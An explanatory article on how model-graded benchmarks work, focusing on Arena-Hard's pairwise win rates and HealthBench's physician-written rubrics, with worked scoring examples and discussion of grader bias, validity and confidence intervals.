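# Arena-Hard, HealthBench and the reliability of model-graded evaluation

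## Grading answers that have no single correct version

A language model benchmark is a set of prompts and a rule for scoring the answers. The rule is easy to write for arithmetic, because a program can compare each answer with a key. But much of what people ask chatbots for, such as advice, an explanation or a short story, has no single correct answer. In model-graded evaluation, a second language model, called the grader, scores the answers (research papers often call it an "LLM judge" or "autograder"). Arena-Hard and HealthBench are two widely used benchmarks that work this way. Arena-Hard's grader picks the better of two answers, while HealthBench's grader checks an answer against criteria that physicians wrote.

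Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a ready-made software version of the benchmark, gives the example of a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes whose doctor wants to start her on insulin. She writes that she is afraid of needles and worried about low blood sugar, and asks what she should know. A good reply could start with either concern and could be three sentences long or thirty.

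### Answer keys and reference answers

A test-writer could turn the subject into a multiple-choice question that asks which of four options is a sign of low blood sugar. A correct answer would show that a model can pick "shakiness" out of a list, but not whether it would mention shakiness on its own or notice that the woman is afraid.

Multiple-choice questions are also easier than they look. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to guess the right option without seeing the question. It reached 83% on TruthfulQA v2, where chance is 50%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options per question, where chance is 10%. They propose letting the model answer freely and having a second model check whether the answer means the same as a reference answer. On a set of mathematics problems,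 even a very small checker scored 0.97 for agreement with the true grades, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.26 for multiple choice. But this method needs a question specific enough to have one right answer, and the insulin question does not have one.

An older method counts the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, a common measure of this kind, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Suppose the reference includes the sentence "If you feel shaky, take some sugar." The answer "If you feel shaky, take some insulin" matches six of the seven words but could put someone with low blood sugar in hospital. "Eat a glucose tablet as soon as trembling starts" is sound advice but matches none of them.

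Real data show the same failure. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) tested answers to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Repeating the question five times scored 20.0 on ROUGE-L, the longest human-written answer scored 21.2, and their own system, which led the public leaderboard at the time, scored 24.4. Yet when people saw the system's answer next to the human one, they chose the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%. Newer measures compare numerical representations of meaning instead of words, which helps with paraphrases. But as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues point out in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), somebody would still have to collect references varied enough to cover all the valid answers.

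### Voting on Chatbot Arena

The obvious alternative is to ask people, as Chatbot Arena does on a large scale. This public website began as a research project at UC Berkeley in 2023. A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two models chosen by the site. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that the first is better, the second is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they ask for comparisons instead of scores because thousands of strangers will not apply one scoring scheme in the same way, but each can say which of two answers they prefer.

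To turn votes into a ranking, the site gives every model a score *s* and fits the scores to the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Two models with equal scores each win half the time. A one-unit lead means a 73% chance of winning, and a two-unit lead means 88%. Since only the differences between scores matter, a model can be ranked without being compared with every other model.

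Voters sometimes overlook factual errors, as Chiang and colleagues acknowledge, but the first obstacle for a developer is how long voting takes. By January 2024 Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes, some 8,000 per model, and was gathering 1,000 to 2,000 a day. At that rate, collecting 8,000 votes for one model would take all of the site's traffic for four to eight days. A team that wants to compare each day's version of its model with the previous day's can't wait that long. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, gives this as a reason for automating evaluation. The site, called Arena since January 2026, had collected more than 82 million votes by June of that year, according to *$100M in eight months* by its chief executive, Angelopoulos.

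Careful grading by hand is slow. When Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge pairs of answers and look up the facts, each pair took three to five minutes, so a thousand pairs would take at least fifty hours. The PyPI page for *AlpacaEval*, an early model-graded benchmark, lists paid crowdworkers at $300 and about ten hours per thousand comparisons. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did the same number for $13.60 in 24 minutes.

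### Three formats, one answer

Suppose a model gives the woman this reply (Answer A): "Doctors usually add insulin when tablets no longer control blood sugar. Check your level before meals and at bedtime, carry glucose tablets in case it drops, and keep to the dose your doctor sets." The advice is sensible but does not mention her fear of needles.

In a **pairwise comparison**, the grader sees Answer A beside a second answer to the same prompt and decides which is better, or calls a tie. Suppose Answer B is "The needles on modern insulin pens are very fine and cause little discomfort. Your clinic can teach you to inject." A grader that puts safety first will choose A. The verdict "A wins" does not record that A did not address the needles, or that both answers are incomplete, and A might lose to a different answer. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly with the number of models,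 and twenty models make 190 pairs. Benchmarks therefore usually compare every model with one fixed opponent, the baseline model, and report each model's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins.

For a **direct numerical score**, the grader sees only Answer A and returns a number, such as 7 out of 10. This takes little compute and doesn't require a second answer, but there is no fixed standard for what a 7 means. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) expected such scores to miss small differences between answers and to shift more than comparisons do when the grader changes.

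People's absolute standards can change over time. On Chatbot Arena, a "both are bad" vote is an absolute judgment, while choosing a winner is a relative one. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. In all fourteen pairs that appeared often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. Voters had become harder to please but still preferred the same models. A model grader with fixed weights would not become stricter with experience, but replacing it with a newer model can change the standard abruptly.

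A **rubric** writes the standard down. It is a list of criteria for one prompt, each worth positive or negative points, and the grader decides for each criterion only whether the answer meets it. Here is Answer A under the rubric that Inspect Evals gives for the insulin question:

| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | 5 | met | 5 |
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | 7 | met | 7 |
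| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 | not met | 0 |
| Refers her to a professional for dosing | 4 | met | 4 |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | not met | 0 |
| Explains in overly technical terms | −2 | not met | 0 |

The rubric score is the points earned divided by the positive points available, here 16/22, or 0.73. If the answer had also invented a clinical fact, it would have scored 8/22, or 0.36. Unlike a 7 out of 10, a rubric score shows where the answer lost points. But somebody has to write a list of criteria for every prompt and decide, for instance, that monitoring is worth one point more than the needles.

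### MT-Bench and AlpacaEval

Model grading became common in 2023, and much of its early credibility came from one experiment. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and role-play. Each question has a follow-up. For example, a model asked to write a travel blog post must then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and then both GPT-4 and a group of 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers.

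On first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with a human on 85% of the comparisons in which both named a winner, and two humans agreed with each other on 81%. This is the origin of the often-repeated claim that model graders agree with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. These figures leave out ties, and two random graders would agree 50% of the time. When ties are included, along with cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict after the two answers swapped places, GPT-4 still agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but the rates fell to 66% and 63%, where chance is 33%.

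MT-Bench later used direct scores. GPT-4 marked each of a model's 160 replies out of 10, and the average was the model's result.

AlpacaEval, from the same year, used pairwise comparison. It grew out of *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator in which language models replaced human raters at a forty-fifth of the cost of crowdworkers. Each model answers 805 fixed instructions, and the grader compares every answer with a baseline model's answer to the same instruction. The first baseline was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that GPT-4 beat 95.3% of the time. A GPT-4 Turbo model later replaced it. A win rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which baseline was used. The developers recommended AlpacaEval for quick checks during development and warned on PyPI against using it for high-stakes decisions such as whether to release a model. They also warned that it favoured long answers,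 and Dubois and colleagues added a statistical correction for length in 2024.

### Bias, repeatability and validity

**Bias** in a grader is a systematic tendency to reward something other than quality, such as length. Similarly, if one person steps on a bathroom scale in a winter coat and another in a T-shirt, the scale adds the coat to the first person's weight every time, which distorts the comparison between them. A scale that reads two kilograms too high for everybody would be less of a problem for comparisons, because the error cancels.

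**Repeatability** is how consistent a grader's verdicts are when the same grading is run again on the same answers. A perfectly repeatable grader can still count something it shouldn't, just as a bathroom scale can give the same reading every time but include the weight of a person's coat.

The AlpacaEval developers tried to put numbers on the two kinds of error. They ran the GPT-4 grader four times on each of about 650 pairs of answers and had four people judge the same pairs. A single run departed from the most common verdict of the other three runs 14.6% of the time. Single humans departed from the majority of the other three people far more often, 34.3% of the time. But the grader's most common verdict differed from the humans' most common verdict on 28.4% of the pairs, and running the grader more often would not have made that go away. (The developers call this second figure "bias".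 It measures distance from the majority of crowdworkers, who have biases of their own.)

**Validity** is the degree to which a score reflects the quality that readers take it to measure. A scale may weigh everyone correctly and still be a poor guide to who is fit, so validity depends on how a measurement is used as well as on the instrument. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes the concepts of validity and reliability from the social sciences and argues that research on graders has concentrated on consistency and neglected validity. Early studies mostly checked whether graders' scores correlated with human judgments. That is one of seven kinds of evidence for validity that the paper lists, and it is weak if the human judgments are unsound.

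Scores also have some error from the choice of prompts, since another set would have given a somewhat different average. The usual way to estimate this error is the bootstrap. For example, the ten scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 have an average of 0.67. A computer draws ten scores at random from this list, putting each one back after drawing it, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the new average. After a thousand rounds, the range that holds the middle 95% of those averages is the 95% confidence interval, here roughly 0.58 to 0.76. The interval does not account for grader bias, such as overrating long answers, because every redraw uses the same biased scores.

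A benchmark separates two models when their confidence intervals do not overlap. By this measure, MT-Bench soon became outdated. Among twenty leading models from spring 2024, Li and colleagues found that MT-Bench could separate only 22.6% of pairs, while human votes on Chatbot Arena separated 85.8%. They built Arena-Hard to get closer to Chatbot Arena's figure without using human voters.

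## How Arena-Hard turns pairwise verdicts into a win rate

Chatbot Arena had a large stock of real questions, but many were trivia or greetings such as "Yo, what up my brother", which almost any model can answer. Li and colleagues therefore wrote BenchBuilder, a program that uses language models to pick out demanding prompts, and ran it on 200,000 prompts from the site. The first version of Arena-Hard (v0.1, April 2024) consists of the 500 prompts BenchBuilder selected and a procedure for grading the answers.

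### Choosing 500 prompts

BenchBuilder first drops duplicates, non-English prompts and multi-turn conversations. An embedding model then turns each remaining prompt into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for prompts with similar meanings, and a clustering algorithm uses these numbers to group similar prompts into topics. This produced about 4,000 topics, from mathematical proofs to flirting by text message.

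Next, GPT-4 Turbo scores each prompt from 0 to 7, giving it one point each for asking for a specific output, needing domain knowledge, having several parts, requiring problem-solving, calling for creativity, demanding technical accuracy and relating to the real world. "Yo, what up my brother" scores 0. A question about who was US president in 1975 scores 4. A physics problem about an accelerating aeroplane scores 6, missing only the point for creativity, and a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video scores 7.

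BenchBuilder discarded every prompt with fewer than six points and every topic whose prompts averaged less than five. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the release post from LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, gives the topic cut-off as six. From the more than 500 topics that remained, the program drew 250 at random and took two prompts from each, so common topics have no more weight than rare ones. The scoring costs about $500 with GPT-4 Turbo, which is cheap enough to repeat when the old prompts start to appear in training data. Li and colleagues checked GPT-4 Turbo's labels on 200 prompts against the majority vote of three other models, with no people involved, and found 85.6% agreement.

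The six-point rule favours technical prompts, because a prompt can lack only one of the seven qualities. A request for a love poem does not need technical accuracy or, usually, problem-solving, so it fails however well it is worded. The insulin question would probably fail too, since it does not ask for one well-defined output or call for a creative solution. When GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled 75,000 Chatbot Arena prompts the same way, only 17.9% reached six points. The published file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, starts with the topic "Concurrency, Sockets, and Webhooks". One of its prompts asks for C++ code that reads network packets from port 888. Li and colleagues list the bias toward technical prompts among the benchmark's limitations, along with its lack of longer conversations and languages other than English.

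### Five verdicts and two orders

The tested model answers all 500 prompts, and the grader compares each answer with the baseline model's answer to the same prompt. In v0.1 the baseline is GPT-4-0314, the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and the grader is GPT-4 Turbo.

Arena-Hard instructs the grader to write its own answer first, then compare the two answers being judged with it and correct any mistakes. This makes the grader work through the problem before giving a verdict, although the attempt isn't blind because the grader's input already contains both answers. The grader then considers whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise, whether creativity matters, and what is missing. Finally, it chooses one of five verdicts: A is significantly better, A is slightly better, a tie, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better.

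Li and colleagues print one such grading in full. The prompt is a request for a folk tune in ABC notation, which writes music as letters and numbers. The grader composed its own tune, then judged GPT-4's slightly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo's because it had a more traditional two-part structure. It found no significant mistakes in either. Both tunes are marked as having four beats to the bar, but GPT-4's bars contain two and GPT-3.5 Turbo's contain three. The grader missed these errors, which can be found by counting, though GPT-4's tune may still be the better one.

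Graders also tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the grader judges every pair a second time with the answers swapped. That makes 1,000 verdicts per tested model, which cost $20 to $25 in 2024.

### From verdicts to a win rate

Arena-Hard counts a slight preference as one win, a strong preference as three wins, and a tie as half a win for each model. According to LMSYS, the extra weight on strong preferences helps separate models.

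The benchmark then fits the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that Chatbot Arena uses for its votes. If the baseline model's score is fixed at 0 and the tested model's score is *s*, the formula becomes:

win rate = P(tested model beats baseline) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose a benchmark has only four prompts, and the grader returns these eight verdicts:

| Prompt | Tested model's answer shown first | Tested model's answer shown second | Wins for tested model | Wins for baseline |
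|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tested slightly better | tested slightly better | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | tested slightly better | tie | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | tested slightly better | baseline slightly better | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | baseline significantly better | baseline significantly better | 0 | 6 |
| Total | | | 4.5 | 7.5 |

The fit looks for the value of *s* that makes these results most probable. If *p* is the win rate, that means maximising 4.5 ln *p* + 7.5 ln(1 − *p*), which peaks where *p* equals the tested model's share of all wins:

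p = 4.5 / (4.5 + 7.5) = 0.375, so s = ln(4.5 / 7.5) = −0.51

The tested model's win rate is 37.5%, even though it won two prompts, drew one and lost one. If every verdict had counted once, it would have had 4.5 wins out of 8, or 56%. The heavy loss on prompt 4 put it below the baseline. An Arena-Hard win rate is therefore not the percentage of prompts on which a model gave the better answer.

The weighting makes a large difference on real data too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a table of v0.1 results for 72 models, averages GPT-4's verdicts on an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 1. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scores 0.68 there, but its win rate against the same baseline model was 82.6% on the first official leaderboard.

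With a single opponent, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the same result as dividing 4.5 by 12. It becomes useful when developers add terms for length and formatting to the formula, an adjustment known as style control. It also predicts results between models that were not compared directly. On the first leaderboard, GPT-4 Turbo's 82.6% corresponds to *s* = 1.56 and Claude 3 Opus's 60.4% to *s* = 0.42. The difference of 1.14 implies that GPT-4 Turbo would win 76% of the weighted comparisons between them. Arena-Hard never checks such predictions, because it compares each model only with the baseline.

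The benchmark computes confidence intervals by bootstrap, resampling the verdicts 100 times and repeating the fit each time. Most intervals on the first leaderboard extended two or three percentage points either side of the win rate. The baseline model scores exactly 50% by definition and has no interval.

### The 2024 validation

**Separability** is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. On the first leaderboard, the intervals for Claude 3 Opus (57.1 to 62.8) and an early GPT-4 Turbo (75.8 to 80.4) did not overlap, while those for Claude 3 Haiku (38.7 to 44.0) and Llama 3 70B (38.6 to 43.5) overlapped almost completely.

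A benchmark can separate models and still put them in the wrong order. Ranking them by the length of their names would separate most pairs. Li and colleagues therefore also measured **agreement with confidence**, which compares the benchmark with a reference ranking, here Chatbot Arena's. For each pair that the human votes separate, the benchmark gets +1 if it separates the two models in the same order, −1 if it separates them in the opposite order and 0 if it cannot separate them. The result is the average. Despite its name, this measure compares rankings of models and does not show how often the grader and a person prefer the same answer. (Li and colleagues describe an average over all pairs, but that could not exceed 85.8%, the share of pairs that the votes separated. The definition in LMSYS's post fits the published figures.)

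They applied both measures to the twenty models from spring 2024:

| | Arena-Hard v0.1 | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% | 85.8% |
| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% | – |
| Rank correlation | 93.2% | 91.9% | 89.9% | – |

Rank correlation measures how similarly two lists are ordered, with 100% meaning the order is identical. MT-Bench did well on it because its scores were in roughly the right order, although most were too close together to tell models apart. Arena-Hard's advantage over MT-Bench is large, but AlpacaEval, with its correction for length, was only four points behind Arena-Hard on separability and eight on agreement.

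LMSYS also used each benchmark to forecast the probability that one model ranks above another, and graded the forecasts by Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Arena-Hard scored 0.07, MT-Bench 0.09 and AlpacaEval 0.11. A random sample of 20,000 human votes scored 0.08, so Arena-Hard's 1,000 verdicts per model predicted the full Chatbot Arena ranking about as well as 20,000 votes did. LMSYS recommends the benchmark as a cheap forecast that helps developers choose between models, not as a certificate of quality.

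Arena-Hard's agreement with the human ranking comes partly from its choice of prompts. Li and colleagues drew two sets of 500 random Chatbot Arena prompts and graded every set in one order only. Agreement with confidence was 57.5% and 66.1% for the random sets and 84.2% for Arena-Hard. The filter also raised agreement on WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, where 250 filtered prompts reached 88.6% and 250 random ones reached 36.4%. Harder prompts therefore predicted the overall human ranking better than a representative sample did.

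But agreement with confidence fell from 90.9% to 66.7% on the same prompts when Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the grader. The twenty models' scores also ranged widely, from 82.6% for GPT-4 Turbo to 8.6% for Vicuna 33B, which makes them easier to rank than models with similar scores.

### Where the 98.6% comes from

The most quoted figure about Arena-Hard is a 98.6% correlation with human preferences, which appears in the abstract of the 2024 paper. It holds only when style control is applied to both sides, the grader's verdicts and the human votes. Li and colleagues report four comparisons:

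| Human votes used as the reference | Style control on Arena-Hard | Agreement with confidence | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All English prompts | no | 90.9% | 93.2% |
| Hard English prompts | no | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| Hard English prompts, with style control | no | 94.4% | 94.9% |
| Hard English prompts, with style control | yes | 98.6% | 98.6% |

The 98.6% figure also appears without style control, but there it is the agreement with confidence, measured against votes on hard prompts only. The top row shows how well a plain Arena-Hard win rate predicted the general English ranking. All four rows describe the order of twenty models, not how often the grader picks the answer a person would pick.

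### Version 2.0

By late 2024 the original baseline was too weak for the best models. OpenAI's o1-mini led Stanford AIMS Lab's table with an average verdict of 0.79, where 0.75 would mean slightly better than the baseline every time. Version 2.0 appeared in spring 2025 on LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, the benchmark's download page (LMArena was Chatbot Arena's name at the time). It has two parts:

| | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
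|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 500 | 250 |
| Content | 253 coding, 247 mathematics | poems, stories and similar requests |
| Baseline model | o3-mini (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) |

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) is the source for the split between coding and mathematics, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the baselines. The official grader is Google's Gemini 2.5, with style control. The documentation offers OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as an alternative, and many published scores use it. The grader's instructions for the hard prompts are word for word the same as in 2024.

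The hard prompts in v2.0 are even more technical than those in v0.1, and the creative prompts fill some of the gap that the seven qualities left. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), which uses the creative prompts, lists poetry, rap and dialogue among their genres. It has a grader score each text from 1 to 10 for creativity, relevance and language rather than computing a win rate, so a result labelled "Arena-Hard v2.0" may come from a different kind of grading.

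Apparently no one has published a validation of the creative-writing part against human votes. The 2024 study tested v0.1, which used different prompts, a different baseline model and a different grader. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Categories* describes how a model sorts the site's prompts into groups, including creative writing, so researchers could check whether the grader's ranking matches the votes in that group. A match would not show whether the grader or the voters recognise good prose.

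Some sources cite the earlier benchmark's 98.6% correlation for v2.0, although nobody measured it on v2.0's prompts. *SPARD* (2026), a paper on training methods, includes the figure in its description of v2.0 and then uses the creative-writing part with GPT-4o as the grader. LLM Stats' *Arena-Hard v2*, a web page that collects scores, also gives 98.6% for v2.0.

### How laboratories use it

Developers mostly report Arena-Hard v2.0 as one line in a long table of results, under a heading such as "chat". NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives win rates for three small models:

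| Model | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 72.1% | 63.2% | 67.65% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 49.6% | 66.0% | 57.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.2% | 25.9% | 48.55% |

The average hides how much the models' relative performance varies by type of prompt. GPT-OSS 20B almost equals Nemotron on coding and mathematics but scores far below it on creative writing, while Qwen3 is the best of the three at creative writing and the worst on hard prompts. The average also gives the hard and creative parts equal weight, so each creative prompt counts twice as much as a hard one, and it combines win rates against two different baselines.

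NVIDIA also used the hard part to check whether compression had damaged a model. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the original scored 73.9%, and two copies with weights stored at lower precision scored 76.1% and 76.0%. Compression should not improve a model, so the two-point gain is probably noise. Yorke found several neighbouring models on the leaderboard within about two points of each other, so those gaps may be noise too.

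Laboratories use different settings. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 as the grader and omits style control so that its results can be compared with those other developers publish. This is a sensible reason, but it means that common practice differs from the official configuration.

Arena-Hard is still difficult for small models. *JudgeArena* (2026) tested eight small open models with Google's Gemma 4 31B as the grader, and Arena-Hard v2.0 was the hardest English benchmark for all of them. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI agents each tried to turn the same raw language model into a useful assistant. The raw model had a win rate of 0.6%, the agents' versions scored between 1.9% and 11.2%, and NVIDIA's own version scored 12.0%.

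Leading models score much closer to 100%. With style control, Liu and colleagues give OpenAI's o3, from spring 2025, 86.8% on hard prompts and 92.4% on creative writing. The highest of the 16 scores on LLM Stats is 86.2%, for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. The Bradley–Terry formula flattens out at this end of the scale. Raising *s* by 0.1 adds 2.5 points to a win rate of 50% but only 0.7 to one of 92.4%, so real differences between strong models become hard to tell from noise.

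Some developers rely on other measures of chat quality. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives ratings from blind human votes on Arena, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) includes an in-house "NV Chat Benchmark". Arena was still adding new models in autumn 2026, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena-Hard's published tables date from 2025 and include none of these models. Such models would probably win nearly every comparison against baselines from early 2025. A stronger baseline would separate their scores again, but the new win rates would not be comparable with the old ones.

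## How HealthBench turns physicians' criteria into a score

HealthBench scores each model on its own answers, whereas Arena-Hard compares them with a baseline model's. OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It consists of 5,000 realistic conversations about health, each with its own rubric, and the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in all. According to Inspect Evals, OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) adds that these physicians cover 26 specialties and 49 languages.

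### Seven themes and five axes

Every conversation ends with a message from the user. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of the task: "to provide the best possible response to the user's last message". The model writes only one reply, so any question it asks goes unanswered.

Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes:

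| Theme | What it tests | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | adapting advice to local care and resources | 1,097 | 21.9% |
| Responding under uncertainty | handling ambiguous symptoms and changing medical knowledge | 1,071 | 21.4% |
| Expertise-tailored communication | matching the user's level of knowledge | 919 | 18.4% |
| Context seeking | noticing that information is missing and asking for it | 594 | 11.9% |
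| Emergency referrals | recognising emergencies and directing people to care | 482 | 9.6% |
| Health data tasks | writing clinical notes and similar documents | 477 | 9.5% |
| Response depth | giving the right amount of detail | 360 | 7.2% |

The themes describe situations rather than diseases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) used a language model to sort 3,667 of the conversations by medical specialty. Family medicine (20.8%), internal medicine (20.5%) and emergency medicine (11.5%) made up just over half.

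All conversations count equally, so a theme affects the overall score only in proportion to the number of conversations it contains. Suppose a model averages 0.60 on every theme, and a new version differs only in scoring zero on all 482 emergency conversations. Its overall score would fall only to 0.54, so judging how a model handles emergencies requires the score for that theme.

Each criterion also belongs to one of five axes, which describe the quality it measures:

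| Axis | What it measures | Share of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | how thorough the answer is | 39% |
| Accuracy | whether it is medically correct | 33% |
| Context awareness | whether it responds to the situation and asks for missing details | 16% |
| Communication quality | whether it is clear and uses suitable words | 8% |
| Instruction following | whether it does what the user asked, within the limits of safety | 4% |

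The insulin rubric in the Inspect Evals documentation is best read as an illustration of the method, because it uses categories that HealthBench does not have. It puts the criteria on monitoring and dosing under an axis called "safety" and the conversation under a theme called "diabetes". HealthBench has no separate safety score, so a dangerous dose would presumably count against accuracy, and a missing warning against completeness.

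### From verdicts to a score

The official grader is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. It agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. In the Inspect Evals version, the grader receives the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, and returns "met" or "not met" with a short explanation. Each criterion gets a separate call, so one answer can take ten to twenty calls, and the grader never judges the answer as a whole. A full run needs at least 48,562 verdicts, compared with 1,000 for the first version of Arena-Hard.

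Let *p* be the points for a criterion, and let *m* be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. The score for one conversation is:

rubric score = Σ (p × m) / Σ (p, for criteria with positive points only)

An answer scores 1 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one.

Suppose a man writes that his father's speech became slurred half an hour ago and one arm has gone weak. He asks whether to book a doctor's appointment for tomorrow. The model's reply is to call an ambulance, write down when the symptoms started, and give his father an aspirin while they wait. Aspirin can make a stroke worse if bleeding caused it, and only a scan can rule out bleeding.

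| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance at once | 10 | met | 10 |
| Explains that these are signs of a stroke and that early treatment matters | 7 | not met | 0 |
| Tells him to note when the symptoms began | 5 | met | 5 |
| Uses plain language throughout | 3 | not met | 0 |
| Recommends aspirin before a scan | −8 | met | −8 |

rubric score = (10 + 5 − 8) / (10 + 7 + 5 + 3) = 7/25 = 0.28

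For a negative criterion, "met" means that the answer made the mistake. Without the aspirin, the same answer would have scored 15/25, or 0.60.

How much a mistake lowers the score depends on the rest of the rubric. Losing eight points lowers the score by 0.32 here, but if the physician had written criteria worth 100 positive points, the same advice would have lowered it by only 0.08. Positive criteria work the same way, so a five-point criterion in a short rubric can affect the score more than a ten-point criterion in a long one.

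A single conversation can score below zero. An answer that only recommended aspirin would get −8/25, or −0.32. HealthBench keeps negative scores when it averages across conversations, then clips the average to between 0 and 1. Conversations scoring 0.90, 0.28 and −0.32 average 0.29. If each score were clipped first, the average would be 0.39, and the worst answer would lower it no more than an empty one. Clipping the average changes the result only for very weak models, whose average would otherwise be negative.

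The benchmark can also calculate a score for each axis, using only that axis's criteria. These scores can vary widely. In the insulin rubric, accuracy has one positive criterion, worth 5 points, and one penalty of 8 points for making up clinical information. An answer that explains why doctors prescribe insulin but also invents a clinical fact would have an accuracy score of (5 − 8)/5, or −0.6. Such extremes average out over thousands of conversations, but a theme or axis with few criteria will still have a noisier score than the whole benchmark.

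A model can score 0.60 on HealthBench by earning 60% of the points on every conversation, or by writing perfect answers to 60% of the conversations and worthless answers to the rest. The score therefore doesn't show what share of the answers were good enough to use, and these two models would pose very different risks to patients.

### Answers that score well

Completeness and accuracy together account for 72% of the criteria. If every criterion were worth the same positive number of points, a model that went from meeting half of the completeness criteria to meeting three quarters would gain 9.75 points out of 100. Going from meeting none of the communication criteria to meeting all of them would add only 8. (The true figures depend on the points, which these shares do not take into account.)

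Answers can also earn points for extra material under some accuracy criteria. In the insulin rubric, "Explains indication for insulin therapy" is an accuracy criterion, but an answer without the explanation is incomplete rather than wrong.

Context awareness in principle has the opposite effect, because the best reply to a vague question may be another question. But the model gets only one reply, so an answer that only asks "How old is the child?" loses any points for advice. An answer that asks the question and then covers both infants and older children can earn points for both the question and the advice. In a real conversation, only asking the question might be better, because the parent would reply and get advice that fits the child's age.

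Under the stroke rubric, the answer "Call an ambulance now. This can't wait until tomorrow" earns 13 of 25 points, or 0.52. A longer answer that meets all four positive criteria but also recommends aspirin earns 17, or 0.68, even though the shorter answer is safer. A physician could prevent this by giving the ambulance criterion more weight or by penalizing the aspirin recommendation more heavily, but the scoring rule includes no way to fail an answer for one dangerous sentence.

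OpenAI recognises part of the problem. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, so developers could use length to raise scores without making a model more useful. OpenAI now reports length-adjusted scores, which deduct points for answers longer than 2,000 characters and add points for shorter ones. The older scores are raw, meaning they are not adjusted for length.

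### The Hard and Consensus subsets

**HealthBench Hard** consists of 1,000 of the more difficult conversations. OpenAI published a chart comparing seven of its models on the full benchmark and on the subsets when it released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. These are five of them, with raw scores out of 100:

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 |
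| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5 | 10.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6 | 30.0 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 |

GPT-4o's score of exactly 0.0 is probably a result of clipping. Its average may have been below zero, meaning its penalties outweighed the points it earned, but the published score does not show by how much. A noticeably better version could still score 0.0.

**HealthBench Consensus** covers 3,671 conversations with 34 criteria, each of which applies to many conversations. The criteria describe important behaviours that physicians strongly agree on, and OpenAI labels the subset in its chart as validated by at least two physicians. The subset is meant to reduce noise from criteria that reflect one doctor's opinion.

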